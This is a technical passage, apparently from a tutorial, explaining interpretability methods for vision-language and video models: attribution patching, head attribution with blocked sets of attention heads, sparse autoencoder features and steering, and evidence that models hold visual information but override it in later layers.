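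One pair of clips is too little evidence for that conclusion. Any other difference between the two videos could also grow through the layers, and two different strikes might produce the same pattern. The recovery measure also tracks an internal difference, while the model labeled both clips "bowling". Zeroing the 10% of tokens that contributed most to that label lowered its score only from 17.0 to 16.7 for the strike and barely at all for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as a sign that the network represents the outcome separately from the label. A simpler explanation for the small drop is that the rest of the scene still looked like a bowling alley.

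The size of an internal change can also be a poor guide to its effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the robot's actions but changed the overall arrangement of the hidden states comparatively little.

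Patching every layer and position takes a separate run each time. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which needs two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (clean state − altered state) · gradient of the output measure

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two states. Wulff and Cangelosi found that it closely followed the results of full patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in the other model, π0.5. The estimate is best suited to finding candidates that a tester then checks with full patching.

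### Attention heads and their backups

Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) searched ten models for the heads that carry information from the image to the words. They asked each model to name the main object in a still image and used 200 images for which it had answered correctly.

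Blocking one head at a time found little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. The researchers suspected that other heads were compensating, so they developed head attribution, which blocks many heads together:

1. Choose a set of heads and block the image information that passes through them.
2. Record the model's score for the correct word, scaled to 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when none is.
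3. Repeat with many different sets.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the heads left intact: score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if its head is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and θ is that head's estimated contribution. Suppose the model can name the object as long as either of two heads is intact. Blocking only one changes nothing, so single-head tests give both a score of zero. Testing all four combinations gives 0 when both heads are blocked and 1 otherwise, and the best-fitting formula gives each head a θ of 0.5.

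That formula is only an approximation, since it predicts 1.25 with both heads intact. It worked fairly well on the real models, explaining on average more than 77% of the variation in the score for each one. Kim, Kang and colleagues blocked a head by replacing its image information with an average instead of zero, because zeros could push the network into an unfamiliar state.

They then checked the ranking in two ways. Starting with every head blocked, they restored the highest-ranked heads until the score passed 0.8. Starting with every head intact, they blocked the highest-ranked heads until it fell below 0.2. The second test required many more heads, especially in larger models. A small group of heads is apparently enough, but other heads can compensate when that group is blocked. A head's contribution didn't necessarily match how much attention it gave the image.

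These results cover one simple task on still images. On video, comparing frames might rely on different heads than recognising objects does, so a tester would need to repeat the procedure with questions of each kind.

### Turning activations into readable features

One channel of a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state a as a longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct a from that list:

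h = ReLU(Wa + b), reconstruction = Vh + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and W, V, b and c are learned during training. Training commonly minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of h. The error term preserves the information, and the penalty keeps most features off. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Researchers can then change a feature and see how the output changes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, added an autoencoder to one layer of a LLaVA-NeXT model and found a feature that responded to canoes and kayaks. When they held it at a high value, a story that had started in a cosy living room became one about paddling. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that changing features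 in the vision encoder alone also steers LLaVA's output.

Forcing a feature to a high value shows that it can influence the text. To find out whether the model relied on it for a particular clip, a tester should erase it where it is naturally active and see whether the answer changes. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so the tester should compare the result with a run that uses the same autoencoder but leaves every feature unchanged.

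Features are harder to interpret when a model combines video and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that ordinary sparse autoencoders struggle to learn consistent concepts across images and words. For example, a feature for a visible smile may have no counterpart that responds to the word "smile". *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that standard sparse autoencoders separate video into readable concepts but destroy the temporal structure needed to follow those concepts from frame to frame.

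A readable feature can still be a shortcut. In the sarcasm clips from two television channels, the autoencoder might find a clear feature for the first channel's logo, and erasing that feature might change the model's label. The tester would then have found a cause of the decision that the model should not be using. Since every flat face appears under that logo, the autoencoder could also combine the two cues in one feature, and someone who looked at the clips that activated it might reasonably name it "flat face".

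### Evidence that the model encodes but overrides

Several researchers argue that models often hold the right visual evidence but fail to use it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes earlier work on this problem, which Liu and colleagues called "seeing but not believing".

Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about the order of events in video in *SPOD*. In three models, they measured how unevenly each frame's hidden state resembled those of the other frames. Frames at scene changes scored about 2.8 times as high as static frames, and the difference peaked near layer 10. Their method finds the main directions in which the hidden states change between frames. At the last layer, it strengthens those directions and weakens others derived from the text. They report better results on three benchmarks without retraining.

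The high scores at scene changes show that the models distinguish different pictures, but they could do this without encoding the order of events. The improved answers are stronger evidence, but weakening the text's influence could improve answers even if no temporal information had been suppressed. A useful control would be to strengthen and weaken random directions by the same amounts.

Other results suggest that some errors begin earlier. Kim, Kim and Han traced wrong answers to questions about opposite actions, such as putting on or taking off a jacket. The wrong option reached the output by much the same route as correct options did, so a normal-looking path from video to answer can carry the wrong information. Blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less likely for some clips, which suggests that the model had combined the frames incorrectly. It made the wrong answer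 more likely for others, as if the model were already relying on a static cue.

In the temporal items that Testa and colleagues studied, models that chose the false description initially favoured the true one and switched only in the last layers. This late switch looks like an override, but the preference for certain time words could also explain it. The early preferences may also be unreliable, because the researchers measured them with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate states that it wasn't trained to read.

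Combining several methods on the same clips would give stronger evidence. Suppose a model labels praise given with a smile as sarcastic. If patching shows that information about the smile has reached the text tokens by a middle layer, and blocking a few later heads changes the answer to "sincere", those heads probably overrode that information. The tester would also need to block the same number of other heads in those layers as a control, and check that blocking the original heads doesn't also change the answer to "sincere" for praise given with a flat face.
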